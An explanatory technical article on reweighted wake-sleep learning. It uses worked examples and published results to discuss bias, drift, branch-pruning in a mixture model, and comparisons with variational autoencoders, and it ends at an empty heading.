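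The gap of 0.6 between wake and sleep is modest, given confidence intervals of about ±0.4 on the main MNIST results in "Reweighted Wake-Sleep". But the paper repeated the comparison on other architectures and found that using both updates generally worked best, so its later experiments used both.

The gains over plain wake-sleep were much larger. The next table gives the negative log-probability per image, so lower is better. In the last column, the inference network uses NADE layers, in which each unit's probability depends on the units already sampled in the same layer.

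| Hidden units in the model | Wake-sleep | Reweighted, independent units | Reweighted, dependent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 200, 200 | 106.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

The inference network in the last column has dependent units, so it can represent the competing causes involved in explaining away. Both reweighted columns use the same generative model, and allowing dependence in the inference network improves the result by 8.1 with one hidden layer but only 1.2 with three. The independence assumption therefore hurt shallow models more. Dependence also makes sampling slower, because the units in a layer have to be sampled one after another.

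The results were good but not decisive compared with the best methods of the time. On outlines of objects from the CalTech 101 collection, the best reweighted model scored 104.3, improving on the previous best of 107.8. On eight smaller datasets, it beat four published methods on five, twice by only 0.01. On MNIST, Bornschein and Bengio used their method to retrain the architecture with the best published score, 84.13, and got 84.18, no improvement. Adding particles also stopped helping early, at about 5 for models built from NADE layers and 25 for models with independent units.

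### Why variational autoencoders took over

Variational autoencoders, which appeared at about the same time, train both networks on one objective, the lower bound $L(x)$. Dayan and Hinton had tried this earlier, but their updates were very noisy.

For continuous causes, the *reparameterisation trick* avoids this problem. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and $z$ is computed as $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a standard random number. With $\epsilon$ fixed, $z$ varies smoothly with the network's weights, so backpropagation can compute how a small change in each weight would affect the bound. One sample then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Bornschein and Bengio acknowledge the contrast with their own method, which is biased at one sample and becomes less biased only gradually as samples are added. In 2019, Finke and Thiéry described the importance-weighted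 descendant of the autoencoder as more popular than reweighted wake-sleep.

The trick fails when causes are discrete. If the probability of "ill" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, most samples don't change and a few flip from 0 to 1, so the samples have no slope to follow. Wake-sleep's updates require only samples and the slope of a log-probability, which is why *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes it as readily applicable to discrete causes.

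One can also replace a discrete choice with a blend, for example 0.2 of one option and 0.8 of the other. This works if the choice only feeds into a neural network. But Le and colleagues point out that if the model is a program that does different things depending on the choice, a blend forces the trainer to run every branch and mix the results. Twenty binary choices in a row give over a million paths, and a grammar whose rules can call themselves has infinitely many. Reweighted wake-sleep avoids this problem by running only the paths it samples.

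The remaining option for discrete causes is to keep the single objective and reduce the noise. In 2014, NVIL did this by subtracting a learned baseline from the score. For the three-layer MNIST model, its bound was 96.7, compared with 104.4 for plain wake-sleep. A later method, VIMCO, uses several particles and credits each with the difference it makes to their joint score, estimated from the other particles.

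### When more particles hurt

VIMCO builds on the *importance-weighted autoencoder*, which replaces $L(x)$ by a bound that uses $K$ particles:

$$L_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right].$$

With $K=1$ this is the ordinary bound, and it rises towards $\log p_\theta(x)$ as $K$ grows. In the illness example, $\log p_\theta(x) = \log 0.26 \approx -1.35$. With the network still at 0.3, the bound is −1.67 with one particle and −1.54 with two.

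A tighter bound is better for the generative model but can be worse for the inference network. With enough particles, the bound is close to the log-likelihood even if the network is poor, so improving the network barely raises the bound. As Rainforth and colleagues identified in 2018 and Finke and Thiéry explain, the average of the usual gradient estimate for $\phi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, but its random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Using a hundred times as many particles therefore reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth of its previous value. For $\theta$ the ratio improves with $K$, but the generative model can still suffer because it also depends on good guesses from the network.

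Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, argue that the problem comes from the gradient estimate, not the bound. They apply the reparameterisation trick a second time, which removes the noisy part of the estimate without adding bias. On a small Gaussian model, the signal-to-noise ratio of their estimate rose with $K$, while that of the standard estimate fell towards zero. This solves the problem for continuous causes, but neither reparameterisation can be used for discrete ones, for which they suggest a noise-reducing correction term instead.

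In reweighted wake-sleep, the gradient for $\phi$ doesn't fade in this way, because it estimates the slope of the forward KL, which doesn't depend on $K$. More particles improve the estimate. But the algorithm has no single objective for both networks, and Tucker and colleagues warn that this could make training unstable. Finke and Thiéry report that Tucker and colleagues saw the algorithm break down in one experiment, but they doubt that the missing objective was the cause. A modified autoencoder gradient did well in the same experiment, and Finke and Thiéry show that this gradient can be derived from the separate objectives of reweighted wake-sleep. Le and colleagues looked for harm from the missing objective and found none. They consider bias the more relevant criticism.

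### Two kinds of bias

Ideally, the inference network would minimise the forward KL averaged over real observations, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(z \mid x) \,\|\, q_\phi(z \mid x))]$. Neither update minimises this objective, for different reasons.

The sleep update averages over observations generated by the model instead of real ones. Drawing more fantasies doesn't reduce this *data-distribution bias*. It does no harm in the illness example, because the network has a separate output for each test result. Even if positive tests make up 26% of fantasies and 14% of real cases, the network still learns 0.69 for a positive test. The bias matters when one set of weights must handle many different observations, or when the fantasies contain almost nothing like the real ones, as when a new model of images produces mostly noise.

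The wake update uses real observations but approximates the answers. Its *self-normalisation bias* is the gap between 0.44 and 0.69 in the example, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of particles. The number needed depends on how often the network samples a plausible answer.

In theory, both biases disappear if the model comes to match the data and the network comes to match the posterior. Until then, which bias is worse is an empirical question, and the answer varied across Le and colleagues' experiments.

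### Parsing sentences and finding digits

The first task was to parse sentences from a small textbook grammar with six words. The hidden cause $z$ is a parse tree, built by choosing rules at random. For example, a sentence may consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a noun phrase is the word "astronomers" with probability 0.1. The probability of the tree is the product of its rule probabilities. The generative model was given the rules and had to learn their probabilities, while the inference network had to output a tree for each sentence.

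Consider "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". Either the stars come with telescopes or the astronomers used telescopes to see them. Under the true rule probabilities the two trees have probabilities of about 0.0005 and 0.0004, so the posterior is 57% to 43%. A random tree from this grammar produces the sentence less than once in a thousand tries. If the network's guesses were no better than random trees, even 20 of them would include a correct parse less than 2% of the time. The rescaled weights would still sum to one, and the wake update would train the network on whichever wrong tree came closest. (Le and colleagues gave partial credit to trees whose sentence is only a few edits away, since an all-or-nothing rule makes learning difficult.)

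A fantasy avoids this problem because its tree always produces its sentence. The sleep update learned the best inference network and the best rule probabilities on this task, and its lead grew as $K$ rose from 2 to 20. It used more fantasies at larger $K$ to equalise computation. The wake update improved only slightly with $K$, and VIMCO's inference network didn't improve at all. The sleep-trained network's most frequent samples for the telescope sentence were parses of that sentence, while none of the samples shown for VIMCO matched it.

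Two features of the test qualify this result. The model started with the correct rules, so even its first fantasies were sentences of the right language. Data-distribution bias was therefore small from the beginning. Many runs also got stuck generating extremely long trees. Of ten runs per setting, an average of six survived the 100-hour limit with the sleep and wake updates, and slightly fewer did with VIMCO.

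The other task used 50×50 images containing zero, one or two handwritten digits. The model, *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, determines how many objects there are, and then where each one is and what it looks like. The number of objects is a discrete choice that sets how many further variables exist. The wake update improved steadily with more particles, while VIMCO peaked at $K=10$ particles and then declined. The wake update also produced more accurate inference networks, and its results varied less during training.

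The image task is good evidence that extra particles can hurt one method and help the other. Le and colleagues also present it as a case where data-distribution bias dominates, but the evidence for this is indirect because they report no sleep-trained network for comparison. Their Gaussian-mixture experiment is a cleaner test. The wake update worked better when the model started far from the truth, and the sleep update worked better when it started close.

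They also tried using both updates together, as Bornschein and Bengio had recommended. This required twice as much sampling and gave "only minor improvements". The two findings don't conflict much, since the 2014 gain from combining the updates was only about 1 unit over the wake update alone. With a fixed amount of compute, a practitioner should probably choose the sleep update when good guesses are rare and the model is already roughly right, and the wake update in the opposite case.

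### Learning from its own guesses

Another possible weakness of the wake update is that the network learns only from guesses it proposes itself. If it never proposes a certain explanation, reweighting can't recover it. Suppose the network in the illness example gave illness a probability of 0.001 after a positive test. With five particles, 99.5% of updates would contain no "ill" guess. In the rest, the "ill" guess would get a very large weight, which would eventually correct the network, but in a problem with billions of possible explanations the correction may come too late.

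McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, call this a "circular pathology" and conjecture that it explains why wake-trained networks often put nearly all their probability in one small region. This is the opposite of what forward KL should produce. Their argument looks at the quantity whose slope the wake update resembles,

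$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K \sim q}\left[-\sum_k \tilde w_k \log q(z_k \mid x)\right].$$

For continuous causes, a network can make this loss arbitrarily low by concentrating its output in a narrow spike, because samples from a spike have a very high density under the spike. They prove that for any number of particles, some wrong $q$ scores better than the true posterior. In a one-dimensional example with 10,000 particles, where lower is better, the posterior scored 1.4, while spikes in the wrong place scored between −4.7 and −11.8, and the narrowest spike scored lowest.

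McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that wake updates lead to such spikes. Wake updates hold the weights and the sampled guesses fixed when computing the slope, so they don't minimise this quantity. The difference matters in the illness example, where a network that always answers "healthy" would get the best possible score of 0, yet the average wake update points towards the posterior for any output strictly between 0 and 1.

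The experiments are more persuasive. In a standard test problem, the posterior consists of two crescents facing each other. When a flexible network was trained on it by wake updates, the network's distribution collapsed almost to a point within 1,000 steps. In a second experiment, a generative model of digits was trained along with the network. The network inferred nearly the same hidden causes for every image of a zero, so the model reconstructed all the zeros as nearly the same picture. The problem reportedly persisted in some cases even with 1,000 particles.

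One remedy is to draw some guesses from a source other than the inference network. Le and colleagues had found that mixing in 20% uniformly random guesses prevented a related failure, branch-pruning, in their mixture model. On the crescents, McNamara and colleagues drew half of the guesses from the prior. This helped, but the result was still far from the posterior.

Both tests are difficult for importance sampling because only a narrow range of hidden causes fits the data, so nearly all guesses get almost no weight. The tests also used only the wake update. Adding the sleep update might prevent the collapse, because it never draws guesses from the network. Bornschein and Bengio used both updates and reported no such collapse on their digit models.

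### Guesses that don't come from the network

The repair that McNamara and colleagues propose, *SMC-Wake*, takes the network out of the guessing altogether. It uses *sequential Monte Carlo*, which moves a set of particles gradually from the prior to the posterior. The intermediate targets are

$$\gamma_t(z) \propto p(z)\, p(x \mid z)^{\tau_t},$$

where $\tau_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the data have no influence, and at 1 they have their full influence. For a positive test in the illness example, the target probability of illness is 0.20 at $\tau = 0$, 0.43 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $\tau = 1$.

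At each stage the algorithm duplicates particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. It then proposes a small random step for each particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the current target distribution unchanged. Finally, it computes new weights for the next target. The particles and weights from the last stage train the inference network as in a wake update. Because the network had no part in producing these particles, its training no longer depends on its own samples.

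Some self-normalisation bias remains for any finite number of particles, and McNamara and colleagues (2025) warn that training on biased gradients may not converge. To remove the bias, SMC-Wake combines many runs for the same observation. Each run gives an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, and dividing by the average of these estimates, instead of the current run's estimate, makes the bias vanish as runs accumulate. In a test with 50 hidden dimensions, 100 runs of 100 particles trained a better network than one run of 10,000, because a single run tends to end up with copies of only a few distinct particles.

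SMC-Wake recovered both crescents and gave distinct, accurate reconstructions of the digits. On simulated galaxy spectra with 11 unknown parameters, its posteriors were close to those from a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, though somewhat too broad. Wake training was numerically unstable on the same spectra.

Results in high dimensions are less reassuring. On a 50-dimensional Gaussian problem, a memory-saving variant reached an average forward KL of 1,387, compared with 2,339 for a competing method that ran for over ten times as many gradient steps. Both were still very far from the posterior, although the network was flexible enough to bring the KL almost to zero.

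The method also takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate multi-stage procedure for each training observation. An inference network is meant to avoid this kind of work. Doing it once may be worthwhile if the generative model is fixed. If the model is still learning, $p(x)$ keeps changing, and the accumulated runs reflect earlier versions of it. The proofs that the bias vanishes assume a fixed model, although the digit experiment shows that the method can work without one.

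### Uses since 2025

Recent work tends to use individual updates from the algorithm rather than all of it. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (2025) deals with systems of interacting parts that switch between states at random moments. It trains its inference network only on simulated histories, as in the sleep phase, and updates the generative model with weighted histories from sequential Monte Carlo. The network helps guide that sampler, so a poor network makes the model update less accurate, but the network is not trained on its own output.

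*Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (2025) keeps the wake update. It trains a network to sample from distributions that arise in physics and combinatorial optimisation, using the update's weighted gradient on the network's own samples. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) also draws several candidates and weights them by $p/q$, but picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The justification is based on the importance-weighted autoencoder.

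*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) makes the fullest recent use of reweighted wake-sleep in a language model, applying it to StarCoder2-3B, which writes program code. A parser first labels each piece of a program with its grammatical role, such as "statement". The hidden cause $z$ is the choice of whether to keep or drop each label in the text. These two options can't be blended, because dropping a label shifts everything after it and changes all later predictions. The generative model and the inference network share one language model and differ only in their output layers. Each step samples four sets of labels, makes a wake update with the weighted sets, and trains the generative model on one set drawn according to the weights.

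On Python, the average loss per token of program text fell to 0.66, compared with 0.77 for ordinary training on the text alone. Training on the text with every label kept gave a higher loss than either, about 0.82, so the benefit seems to come from choosing among the labels. Across ten programming languages, the loss averaged 11.6% lower than with ordinary training. These are Bouayad's own figures, based on the loss during a single pass through the training data. Tests of whether the generated programs run correctly are still to come.

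Bouayad leaves out the sleep update because real code is plentiful. The usual reason for omitting it is that an untrained model produces useless fantasies, which Bouayad notes hardly applies to a model that could already write code before this training began. Bouayad suggests that a later version could restore the sleep update to keep the network closer to the posterior, which would make the weights less variable and reduce the bias of the wake update.

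## What goes wrong when the model that writes the queries keeps changing?

The inference network learns the posterior of the current generative model, but the next wake update changes that model. The queries and their correct answers then change too, which is called drift. Drift does little harm if the network can represent the posterior and learns faster than the model changes. If the network is too slow or too limited, drift can leave the model stuck with a poor fit to the data.

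### Drifting questions and drifting answers

Take the illness model again, with a 20% rate of illness and a test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. This model expects 26% of tests to be positive. Suppose that 70% of real patients test positive, and that training can adjust only the rate of illness. An exact update sets the new rate to the average posterior probability of illness over real patients:

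$$0.7 \times 0.692 + 0.3 \times 0.027 \approx 0.49.$$

Repeating the update gives:

| Exact updates so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate of illness | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Share of fantasies with a positive test | 26% | 49% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| Correct answer to a positive test | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct answer to a negative test | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

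The updates settle at 0.75 because at that rate the model predicts exactly 70% positive tests. As the rate moves toward 0.75, the mix of questions changes (the second row), and so do the correct answers (the last two rows).

The model's queries and their correct answers need not change together. If the model swapped the meanings of $z=0$ and $z=1$, it would still produce 26% positive tests, but the correct answer to a positive test would go from 0.69 to 0.31. In a model with well-separated clusters, moving probability from one cluster to another changes which observations appear but hardly changes which cluster each one belongs to.

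In the illness example, the direct harm comes from the drifting answers, not the drifting questions. If the network kept its original answers of 0.69 and 0.03, every later wake update would give the same rate, 0.49, and the model would stay there, producing too few positive tests. A network always one round behind would still reach 0.75, but would take about twice as many rounds.

### When the loop converges

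Each column of the table is one step of *expectation–maximisation* (EM), the standard method for fitting models with hidden causes. EM computes the exact posterior for every observation and then refits the model. This can't lower the likelihood, because the bound $L(x)$ equals the log-likelihood when the network equals the posterior, and raising the bound from there must raise the log-likelihood by at least as much.

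Wake-sleep training looks like EM with a network in place of the exact posterior. *Two related subjects of the EM algorithm* (Ikeda, 1999) says that the two algorithms differ and that it isn't clear whether wake-sleep converges in general, although researchers had believed it did because of the similarity. *Generative Flow Networks* also notes that wake-sleep, unlike EM, has no guarantee of reaching a maximum of the likelihood.

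The clearest positive result concerns *factor analysis*, a linear model in which a few hidden numbers explain the correlations among many visible ones. For example, a single general ability might explain a student's scores in several subjects. Neal and Dayan (1996), in *Factor Analysis Using Delta-Rule Wake-Sleep Learning*, trained such a model as a linear Helmholtz machine, using only the delta rule in both phases. With one hidden factor, the generative model is

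$$x = g z + \text{noise}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

where $g$ lists how strongly the factor affects each visible number. The inference network guesses $z$ from a weighted sum of the visible numbers, $r^\top x$, plus noise of variance $s^2$. The true posterior has exactly this form, so the network can match it.

In *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara argue that training converges in this one-factor case. They couldn't find a single quantity that always falls during training, so they tracked the free energy instead. They found that only the change to $s^2$ can increase it, while the changes to $g$, to the model's noise and to $r$ never do.

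For example, take a model with one visible number, $g=1$ and noise of variance 1, so the posterior mean is $x/2$ and the posterior variance is 0.5. Suppose the network starts with $r=0$ and $s^2=0.6$. Its guesses are centred on zero whatever the observation, and the hidden factor in the fantasies has mean zero and variance 1, so sleep updates push $s^2$ up towards 1. This raises the free energy, which is lowest at $s^2=0.5$ for any $r$. As $r$ approaches 0.5, the value that sleep updates push $s^2$ towards also falls to 0.5, where the free energy is lowest. In general, $r$ converges regardless of $s^2$, so any rise in the free energy is temporary.

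The argument covers only an idealised version of the algorithm. It treats training as a continuous flow of average updates, but real training takes finite steps based on random samples, and most models have more than one hidden factor.

Ikeda and colleagues also describe a variant with a stronger guarantee, in which the machine "sleeps well". Sleep updates run until the network stops improving, and then a wake update follows. If the network can represent the posterior, forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, and the network reaches it before the model changes. The procedure is then a form of generalised EM, in which each step improves the model but need not find the best one.

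Ay (2020), in *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning*, derives the same condition from a single objective, the KL divergence from the data to the model's observations, which depends on $\theta$ alone. Its exact gradient requires posterior samples, which the inference network approximates. Wake-sleep is then gradient descent on $\theta$, provided that the network catches up with the generative model before each wake update. This partly answers the complaint that the algorithm has no single objective, since the generative model does have one if the sleep phase runs sufficiently faster than the wake phase.

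The condition is hard to meet because running sleep updates to convergence after every small change in $\theta$ takes a lot of computation, and Ay notes that an inference network able to represent every posterior might need to be very large. In practice, people usually make the network about the same size as the generative model, without ensuring that it can represent every posterior.

### A network that can't represent the answers

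More sleep updates don't help if the network's form can't represent the model's posterior. Ikeda and colleagues show this by passing the weighted sum in factor analysis through a nonlinear function. In general, the network then can't match the posterior, and forward and reverse KL have different minima. Even with unlimited sleep updates, the model's parameters don't converge to their maximum-likelihood values.

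Networks that treat hidden units as independent have the same problem. In *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, Vértes and Sahani (2018) point out that such a network biases the learned model whether it is trained with the forward or reverse KL. The forward KL, which the sleep phase uses, may also prevent convergence, because sleep updates needn't raise the likelihood bound even with infinitely many fantasies. They instead use a network that outputs the average values of many nonlinear functions of the hidden causes. These averages can describe a much wider range of posteriors.

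The illness example shows the difference under an extreme restriction, where the network must give the same probability of illness whatever the test result. Sleep updates train it to give the overall rate among fantasies, 0.20. Wake updates then move the model's rate towards the network's output, which is also 0.20. Nothing changes on average, so the model keeps predicting 26% positive tests however many real patients arrive.

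Reverse KL computed on real patients gives a different wrong result. The best constant answer is higher than the model's rate, because most patients test positive. The model's rate rises to match it, which raises the best answer again, and both approach 100%. The model ends up expecting 90% positive tests instead of 70%. This result is also biased, but the bound improves at every step, whereas with the sleep update the model never gets any information from the data.

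(This depends on the test's error rates being fixed. If training could change them too, the model could learn to produce 70% positive tests in both groups, and $z$ would mean nothing.)

### Twenty clusters and a bad start

An inference network can also fail when it is flexible enough to represent the true posterior. Le and colleagues showed this with a simple model that has 20 clusters, numbered 0 to 19. Cluster $c$ produces numbers with mean $10c$ and standard deviation 5. In the real data, the clusters' probabilities increase steadily from about 2% for cluster 0 to about 8% for cluster 19. The means and standard deviations are fixed at their true values, so the generative model only has to learn the 20 probabilities. The inference network takes a number and returns a probability for each cluster. Its single layer of 16 hidden units is enough in practice to represent the true posterior.

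The problem is difficult because the model's initial probabilities fall exponentially with the cluster number, so its first fantasies include almost none from the high-numbered clusters, which are the most common in the data. Each training step used 100 new real data points. Le and colleagues varied the number of particles $K$ from 2 to 20 and gave the sleep update $100K$ fantasies per step so that all methods used comparable computation. They ran each setting ten times and measured how far the learned cluster probabilities and the network's answers were from the true ones.

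They compared the sleep and wake updates with several methods that train both networks on the importance-weighted bound, including VIMCO, plain REINFORCE and RELAX. Plain REINFORCE does nothing to reduce the noise in its updates, while RELAX trains an extra network to reduce it. The table shows which clusters the model still used at the end. The third column follows from the true cluster probabilities.

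| Training of the inference network | Clusters in use at $K=2$ | Real data from dropped clusters | With many particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep update | 0–9 | 67% | Still drops clusters |
| Wake update | 0–14 | 38% | Learns the model well |
| Wake update with 20% uniform guesses | All | None | Learns the model well |
| VIMCO, RELAX, REINFORCE | 0–17 | 16% | No dropped clusters, but a poorer model |

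Le and colleagues call the failure *branch-pruning*. At $K=2$, the model trained with sleep updates puts its highest probability on cluster 9 and no probability on higher clusters, even though two thirds of the real data come from those higher clusters.

They suggest that wake-sleep methods suffer more because the two networks have separate objectives. This explanation fits the ranking at $K=2$, but it can't be the whole cause, since the methods with one objective also dropped clusters. It is also hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that they found no evidence that lacking a shared objective did harm.

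### Why the model stays stuck

Le and colleagues give two reasons why the sleep-trained model can't recover. First, the network already approximates the current model's posterior well, so sleep updates have little left to correct. Second, the model learns from clusters the network proposes, which never include the missing ones.

Suppose the probability of cluster 15 has fallen to one in a million and a real value of 150 arrives, which is that cluster's centre. This value is 12 standard deviations from the centre of cluster 9, so it is more than $10^{31}$ times less likely under cluster 9 than under cluster 15. The exact posterior therefore gives cluster 15 vastly more probability than cluster 9, despite its tiny prior. One exact EM step would bring the high clusters back.

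But the network has hardly ever been trained on a fantasy near 150. Cluster 15 appears about once in 5,000 steps with 200 fantasies per step, and about once in 500 steps at $K=20$, with 2,000 fantasies. The network has to extrapolate from lower numbers and probably outputs cluster 9, the highest cluster it can still identify. The wake phase then raises the probability of cluster 9, so the next fantasies contain no more high numbers than the last ones did. This increase would explain why the model's distribution peaks at cluster 9.

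So the network is accurate on average over the model's queries but badly wrong on most real ones. This is the data-distribution bias. Drawing more fantasies can't reduce it, so the sleep update fails even with many particles. Here the bias also stops the model from improving, and that improvement would have removed the bias.

The wake update does train the network on 150, but only toward clusters that the network guesses. Suppose the network gives cluster 15 a probability of one in a million. With two guesses, the average target for that cluster is about two in a million, barely above the current output. With more guesses (particles), the network is more likely to guess cluster 15, and with many particles the wake update learned all 20 clusters.

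### Mixing in uniform guesses

Le and colleagues' repair changes where the wake update's guesses come from. With probability 0.8, a guess comes from the network, and with probability 0.2 it is a cluster chosen uniformly at random:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(z \mid x) = 0.8\, q_\phi(z \mid x) + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The weights divide by $q_{\text{mix}}$ instead of $q_\phi$, so they still correct for how often each cluster is guessed. Every cluster now has at least a 1% chance per guess. With two guesses for the value 150, cluster 15 comes up about 2% of the time, so the average target is about 0.02 instead of two in a million. As the network starts to guess cluster 15 more often, its own guesses add to the uniform ones and learning speeds up. The wake phase can then raise that cluster's probability in the generative model too.

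At small $K$, this version learned both the model and the network better than every other method. At large $K$, it did about as well as the ordinary wake update. Le and colleagues report that it works for a range of mixing proportions, not just 20%.

The repair relies on having only 20 possible answers. Among billions, a uniform guess would almost never find the right one, so larger problems need guesses that are broad but still plausible. McNamara and colleagues avoid the network's own guesses by starting from the prior, and they leave open how to use the network's guesses again safely. Their method fixes a network that has become too narrow, but it may not fix a model that has dropped a cluster, because the prior is part of that model, so few particles would start in the missing cluster.

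Le and colleagues applied the repair only to the wake update. An equivalent repair to the sleep update would choose the cluster uniformly for some of the fantasies, so that the network regularly trained on numbers near 150 with the right label. But the network would then learn the posterior for an altered prior, which would shift its answers for numbers between two clusters.

### A better start reverses the ranking

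Le and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 20 clusters starting at the same probability, 5%. This time the sleep update learned both the model and the network better than every other method, including the wake update.

With a uniform start, about one fantasy in 20 comes from each cluster, so the sleep update now trains the network on the whole range of numbers from the first step. Every fantasy also has a correctly sampled label. The true probabilities lie between 2% and 8%, so the model's probabilities don't have to move far, and the fantasies it generates change little during training. The wake update still has to train the network on a few of the network's own weighted guesses.

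Both experiments used the same data, networks and two updates, and differed only in their starting probabilities. A ranking of the methods from one starting point is therefore weak evidence for their ranking from another. Practitioners who can choose the starting model should make it broad, even if a narrower one seems a better guess.

### How this differs from model collapse

A generator that repeatedly learns from its own output tends to lose variety, a failure known as *model collapse*. Suppose a generator produces a rare type of case 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them is the rare type, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation would produce it. Even without such a sudden loss, chance errors add up. If $p$ is the estimated frequency of the rare type, $p(1-p)$ falls by 1% per generation on average,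 and $p$ eventually reaches 0 or 1.

A wake-sleep model also produces training data, but it learns only from real observations, paired with causes that the network has guessed. The illness model could therefore move from 26% positive tests to 70%, while a generator trained only on its own output would have drifted randomly away from 26%.

Only half of each training example is therefore real. The model's hidden causes influence the fantasies, the fantasies train the network, and the network supplies the causes for the next wake update. This loop can lead to something like model collapse. The network that ignored the test result is an extreme case. It copied the model's rate of illness, and the model then updated that rate using only the copy, so the rate would change only by chance.

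Rare causes therefore disappear in wake-sleep, as rare cases do in model collapse. If a cause appears in too few fantasies, the inference network stops proposing it, and the generative model then produces it even less often.

Mixing in real data, the usual remedy, works less well for wake-sleep. If a generator trains each time on 10% real data and 90% its own output, its error shrinks on average by a tenth per generation, so a gap of 44 percentage points falls to about 5 after 20 generations. This works because each real example is complete. In the mixture experiment, all 100 observations per step were real, and most came from clusters that the model had dropped, but the model didn't recover. The observations had no cluster labels, and the network gave them the wrong ones. Real data help wake-sleep only if the guessed causes include the right ones often enough.

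### Keeping the network close to the model

The simplest precaution is to make several sleep updates for each wake update. The convergence results support this but don't specify how many, and a fixed ratio wastes computation whenever the model has barely changed.

*GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models* (2023) sets the ratio during training. Its inference network builds a hidden structure piece by piece, and the generative model's scores determine which structures the network should favour, so its targets drift as they do in wake-sleep. The algorithm keeps a running average of the network's training loss and updates the generative model only when that average is below a threshold. Because the posterior tends to become easier to learn during training, the threshold starts high and falls steadily, so later updates require a more accurate network.

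This rule is harder to use with the ordinary sleep loss, the average of $-\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over fantasies. A perfect network has zero loss in GFlowNet-EM, but not here, because some answers are inherently uncertain. In the illness example, a perfect network would score 0.25 at the start, 0.33 after one exact update and 0.28 at the end. The loss can therefore rise because the questions have become harder, even if the network hasn't fallen behind. Where possible, comparing the network with exact posteriors on a few small cases would be a better check.

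Lowering the generative model's learning rate has a similar effect to adding sleep updates, because each wake update then moves the target less, but progress is slower. Freezing the model while the network trains stops drift completely. This is useful for stages of training but not permanently, because the model's errors stay uncorrected while it is frozen. Neither method recovers clusters that a poorly initialized model has dropped, since the network can match such a model perfectly and still never propose them.

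Reusing old fantasies reduces the computation needed to generate training data and preserves queries that the current model rarely generates, but it also preserves outdated answers. Suppose the model's rate of illness has risen to 75%, but half of the training pairs date from when it was 20%. The network would learn a 0.89 probability of illness after a positive test instead of 0.96, and 0.09 after a negative one instead of 0.25. An exact wake update based on those answers would lower the model's rate of illness from 0.75 to 0.65.

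One can correct the old pairs by weighting each one by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Ill patients then get a weight of 3.75 and healthy patients about 0.31, which restores the correct answers. But the weights also restore the new model's mix of questions, so questions that have become rare count for little again. To keep the rare questions in training, one can save only the old observations and get fresh answers by weighting new guesses, as in a wake update. That protects against forgetting, but it would have done little for the high clusters in the mixture experiment, because the badly started model had hardly ever produced observations from them.

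## Are self-generated queries biased toward easy questions?

Self-generated queries are biased toward questions that are likely under the generative model, which draws each question with probability $p_\theta(x)$. An inference network trained on these queries hardly ever sees unlikely questions, so it can do badly on real questions that are rare under the model. But the queries aren't biased toward questions the network already answers well, unless some other part of training makes what it learns from depend on its success.

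### Common, unsurprising and solved questions

An easy question could be *common*, meaning that the model generates it more often than most others. It could be *unsurprising*, meaning that its surprise, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, is no higher than is typical for fantasies. Or it could be *solved*, meaning that the network's answer is already close to the model's posterior.

Suppose a model generates records of 100 medical tests, and each result is normal with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The most common record has no abnormal results, but it accounts for only about one fantasy in 38,000. A typical fantasy has around ten abnormal results. Any particular record with ten is billions of times rarer than the all-normal record, but it is unsurprising because most fantasies have a similar number of abnormal results. A real record with 50 abnormal results is both rare and surprising. The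 model would practically never generate one, so the network would not be trained on anything like it.

A question appears equally often whether or not the network has solved it, because fantasies are drawn from $p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)$, which doesn't contain the network's weights $\phi$. If anything, sleep updates concentrate on unsolved questions, since the average step grows with the gap between the network's answer and the posterior. In the illness example, the network starts by giving every patient a 50% chance of illness. Negative tests make up 74% of fantasies, and they produce the largest corrections at first because their posterior, 3%, is furthest from the network's answer. Common questions do tend to become solved as training goes on, because the network is trained on them more often.

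### When the network's success decides what it learns

The network has some influence over later fantasies through the wake phase, which is how branch-pruning removes questions whose causes the network can't recognise.

A trainer can also introduce the bias directly, by keeping only the fantasies that the network answers correctly. Suppose the illness model generates 1,000 fantasies and the network already gives the exact posterior. The network samples a guess for each fantasy, and the trainer keeps the pair only if the guess matches $z$. On average, the trainer keeps about 149 of the 260 positive tests and 701 of the 740 negative ones. The share of positive tests, which are the harder question, falls from 26% of the training set to under 18%.

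The filter also corrupts the answers. About 125 of the 149 surviving positive cases are ill, so a network trained on them answers 0.84 instead of 0.69. If the trainer filters fresh fantasies with this new network and trains again, the answer rises to 0.92, then 0.96, and it keeps approaching certainty. Plain sleep sampling avoids this by keeping all 80 healthy patients with positive tests. (Some language-model schemes push the other way and reward the proposer for difficult questions.)

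### What a rare question adds to the loss

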